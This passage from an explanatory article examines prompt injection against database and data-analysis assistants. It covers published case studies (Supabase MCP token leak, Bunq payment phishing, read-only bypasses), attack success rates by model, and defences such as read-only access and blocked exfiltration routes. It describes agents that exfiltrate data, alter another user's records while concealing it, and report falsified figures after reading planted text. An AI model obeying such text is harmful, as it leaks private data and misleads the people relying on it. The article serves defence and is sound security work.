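That fix doesn't help with the complaints. The query is correct and the engine treats the planted text as data, but the model may follow that text when it reads the result. The application gives the model its instructions, the manager's question and the returned rows as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Training can make a model give less weight to commands in the rows, but nothing enforces a boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David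 C says prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. He notes that SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches, and expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build assistants without planning for prompt injection.

Text planted in the data may lead the model to write a harmful query. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, conclude that in such cases the model usually gives the attacker a way to reach an existing weakness, such as a database account with too many rights, rather than creating a new one.

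### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

| Condition | In the shop | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The assistant can read customers' addresses | The attacker has nothing to steal |
| Exposure to outsiders' text | It reads complaints from the website | The attacker can't reach the model |
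| A way to send data out | It can email reports | The data stays inside the shop |

Each step of the theft depends on the one before, so removing any of the three steps blocks this route, but they are hard to recognise. Data can leave through a link or an image in the assistant's reply, because the web address can contain the stolen data and opening it sends that address to the attacker's server. Data can also leave when the assistant writes it to a record the attacker can read. The attacker may be an insider, such as a junior employee who can edit a harmless table but can't read the payroll.

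Permissions alone don't stop the theft. The attacker plants instructions in the data and waits until someone with wider access asks a question that leads the assistant to read them. The assistant then reads the private data under that person's permissions, so the database allows the query.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, were the first to study injected text that leads to harmful SQL. They built a job-advertising website with a chatbot whose account could read and change the whole database. Text stored in one job description made the chatbot tell other users that there were no vacancies. This worked every time on a chatbot that ran a single query per question, and in 60% of attempts on an agent. The agent was open to worse attacks because it could run several queries. In one test it changed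 another user's email address and then answered the original question as if nothing had happened. Written instructions that banned changes to the database did not prevent this kind of attack. The models are now old, and the researchers attacked only their own test site.

The best-known case involving a commercial database product is also a demonstration. In 2025 a team at General Analysis connected the coding assistant Cursor to a database through Supabase's MCP server. A developer asked for the latest support tickets, one of which contained planted instructions. The agent's account was exempt from row-level access rules, so it could read a private table of access tokens and copy them into the ticket, where the attacker could see them. Willison notes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that most earlier attacks of this kind needed a user to combine several tools, whereas this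 server alone met all three conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted instructions and a way to send data out.

Supabase replied that it knew of no customer who had suffered a leak this way, but accepted that the risk was real. It had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow embedded commands, and had experimented with models that detect dangerous content. Both reduced the risk without eliminating it. Supabase now recommends a read-only mode by default, in which queries run as a database user that can't write.

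In April 2026 the security company Blue41 described a weakness it had found in the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) reports a controlled test in which testers sent a two-cent payment with planted text in its description. When the recipient asked about recent transactions, the assistant displayed a fake request to log in again. Blue41 says that it and the bank confirmed the fixes worked. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them.

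The Bunq attack didn't need all three conditions, because the assistant sent nothing to the attacker. It showed a false message inside the bank's own app, where a customer was likely to believe it, and the customer would have handed over the login details. Removing the assistant's access to email would not have prevented this.

Weak read-only protection makes planted text more dangerous, because a manipulated query can then change data. In Anthropic's example PostgreSQL server, a query could end the read-only transaction early. According to Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), a researcher reported the problem in November 2024, eight days after the release. Anthropic fixed the code and retired the project in May 2025, but the downloadable package remained unpatched and still had about 21,000 downloads a week in August.

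Other servers have had similar faults. AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) that planted content could get past the read-only check in its own PostgreSQL server for MCP. If the database account had very broad rights, the attacker could run commands on the computer hosting the database. According to Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*, a vendor's guide, the researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only protection in 14 such servers in 2026. Datadog and AWS reported weaknesses but no thefts.

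The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, since a company may never notice that an assistant leaked something. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found the same kind of vulnerability, including Slack, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to exploit such vulnerabilities.

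### False answers without a leak

Planted text can do harm even if no data leaves the company. Suppose someone adds a file to the shop's shared documents containing a rule to multiply all revenue by 1.5. An assistant that follows the rule will report paid sales in the North as 450 euros instead of 300.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, use a similar example to illustrate how an agent can trust the wrong source. They then tested four open-source agents and two commercial ones, with 25 attacks of each type. An attack meant to mislead counted as successful if the agent's figure came within 10% of the attacker's target. The table shows how often four types worked on the commercial products in May 2026:

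| Planted material | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|
| A document with a false rule that conflicts with the database | 80% | 84% |
| A forged policy that conflicts with the real one | 80% | 88% |
| False facts in column comments, descriptions or notes | 24% | 8% |
| SQL hidden in table fields, to trigger unauthorised actions | 0% | 24% |

Databricks blocked nearly all attempts to make its agent do something forbidden, and often cited the policy it was following. But it was as easy to mislead as the other product, because such agents are meant to use a company's documents to interpret its data. The tests also gave the agents no rule about which source to prefer. A new employee with two conflicting policy documents might well pick the forged one, especially if it looked newer and more detailed.

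An attack that fails to steal data can still make an assistant's answers wrong. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) planted text in an employee database and asked simple questions, such as which department someone worked in. On a medium-sized database, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of the questions correctly without planted text and about 64% with it. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 100% to about 94%. The researchers graded answers by looking for exact keywords, so some answers marked wrong may have been warnings about the planted text.

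Many of the checks on ordinary errors would miss the wrong figure of 450 euros. Comparing it with the query result won't expose the error if the false rule is in the SQL, and repeated attempts can agree because they all read the same file. A careful reader would see the multiplication in a full citation. A semantic layer offers better protection if software builds the query from definitions that outsiders can't edit.

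### Whether training is solving the problem

Developers cite evidence that newer models are much harder to manipulate. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models, so that it could find and fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI says its latest models have already reached the top of the common robustness tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document, without the extra safeguards the company uses in its products. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Cheaper models are improving too, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), which covers Claude Haiku 5.5.

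Naik and colleagues' results also support the case for training, because the models differed so much. Their assistant consisted of several agents, including one that wrote SQL and one that sent emails. The attacker could edit a public table but had no access to the private one, which held employees' social security numbers. An attack succeeded only if the numbers arrived at the attacker's email address after an authorised user had asked an innocent question:

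| Model | Average number of questions per successful theft |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 56 |
| o4-mini | One success in 3,000 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success in 3,000 runs |

These models date from 2025, and their successors are probably more resistant. But some attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 did succeed in other setups. When the planted instruction was to copy the numbers into the public table instead of emailing them, the attack succeeded as often as once in 78 questions. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the SQL and Claude Sonnet 4 only coordinated the agents, attacks succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, so its suspicious wording never reached the stronger one.

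A low rate can still be too high for a company. Naik and colleagues point out that at one success in 500 questions, a firm with 100 employees could leak data within five days. That assumes each employee asks one question a day and every question touches the planted text. If the risk is the same each time, the chance of at least one theft in those 500 questions is

1 − (1 − 1/500)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 63%

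The best recent figures leave a similar gap. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's own testing gave the model 97.13% against indirect injection, compared with 99.99% against attacks typed in directly. If each attempt independently had a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 attempts. Real attacks may be easier or harder to resist than the ones in the test, so this is only an illustration.

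Fixed tests can also make models look safer than they are, because a real attacker who fails will try again. *IterInject* (2026) ran 992 attack cases on four models, none of them from the leading American developers. Only 19 succeeded on the first attempt, but 635 did after repeated attempts. Success rates ranged from 35% for GLM-5.1 to 96% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Replacing the model may also exchange one weakness for another. Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks on one open-source agent with four different models. SQL hidden in table fields had some unauthorised effect in 44% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 48% with GPT-5.2 and 24% with the other two. Forged claims about access rights never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they worked in 24% of tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the two models less affected by the hidden SQL. All four models have since been superseded. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*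 reports successful attacks on the newest leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, though PromptArmor is a security vendor and designed the test itself.

### Limits outside the model

David C and Willison conclude that a company should assume some planted text will get through, and use ordinary software to limit what happens next. The evidence above supports them where theft is concerned. Training lowers the chance of each attack succeeding, but it can't guarantee that none will, whereas a database user without write access can't write whatever the model generates. Each limit has a price:

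| Defence | What it removes | Cost in usefulness | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Damage to records, and writes as a way out | The assistant can't update anything | Links, emails and false answers |
| Leaving out text the question doesn't need | Most contact with planted text | Little for totals, but no help with complaints | Text in fields the company wrongly trusts |
| Separate models for planning and reading | Planted text can't choose the next tool call | The agent can't act on what it reads | A false summary |
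| Approved destinations for links, emails and writes | Most ways out | No reports to new addresses | Leaks through approved destinations, false answers |
| Human approval | Actions that look wrong to the approver | Delay | Actions that look harmless |
| Injection detectors | Obvious attempts | False alarms | Planted text that looks ordinary |

**Read-only access** is reliable only if the database enforces it. The faults in Anthropic's and AWS's servers were in software between the model and the database. AWS calls a dedicated account with minimal rights the strongest control. Even this control has limits. Datadog found that users of Anthropic's server shared connections, so one user could change a setting that made other users' queries fail, without accessing any data.

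**Leaving out unnecessary text** limits a database assistant less than it limits most other kinds of assistant. The query for paid sales in the North returns a single number, which can't contain an instruction. The shop can let the assistant calculate totals freely and block the free-text columns unless a question needs them. Vissers and Van hamme recommend the same for payment descriptions.

When the assistant must read such text, developers can mark it as data. David C says that this makes injection harder, but Supabase's experience shows that a warning around the text is not enough. A stronger design called CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses two models. One plans the work and calls the tools, and the other reads the untrusted text but has no control over the plan. In the shop, the second model could summarise the complaints, and a complaint could not trigger a query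 on customers' addresses, but the manager could no longer tell the assistant to "deal with whatever these customers are asking for". A simpler rule, which Willison helped to formulate, is that an assistant reading someone's text should have no more rights than that person. After reading a complaint from Cy, it could look up Cy's orders but not the region's sales.

**Blocking the routes by which data can leave** has the best practical record. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all the holes on his list, usually this way. The shop could allow links only to its own dashboards and emails only to its own staff. That would protect the addresses, but the manager could still receive a false figure.

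**Human approval** works badly when people have to give it too often. A data agent may run many queries to answer one question, and few managers would read every one. Supabase recommends that users approve each tool call but expects them to tire of it. It also warns that part of a request may be off the screen. Asking for approval only before the assistant sends or changes something would interrupt people less and let them decide at the point where the harm occurs. It would not have helped Bunq's customers, because the assistant only wrote a reply.

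**Detectors** are the weakest defence to rely on alone. Bunq already had filters, but they missed the payment description because it looked ordinary until the assistant combined it with other data. Willison says a product that stops 95% of attacks would count as a failure in web security, since attackers can keep rewording. Detection is more useful for noticing attackers while they try different wordings. They usually need several attempts, so David C advises companies to log tool calls and investigate the failed ones.

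None of these limits fully protects an answer that depends on outsiders' text. If the manager wants a summary of the complaints, some model has to read them, and a planted complaint can distort the summary even if that model has no tools. Here a company depends on better training and on showing the manager the original complaints. David C advises against using a language model for a task if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk. For the shop, that could mean letting the assistant summarise complaints but not issue refunds.
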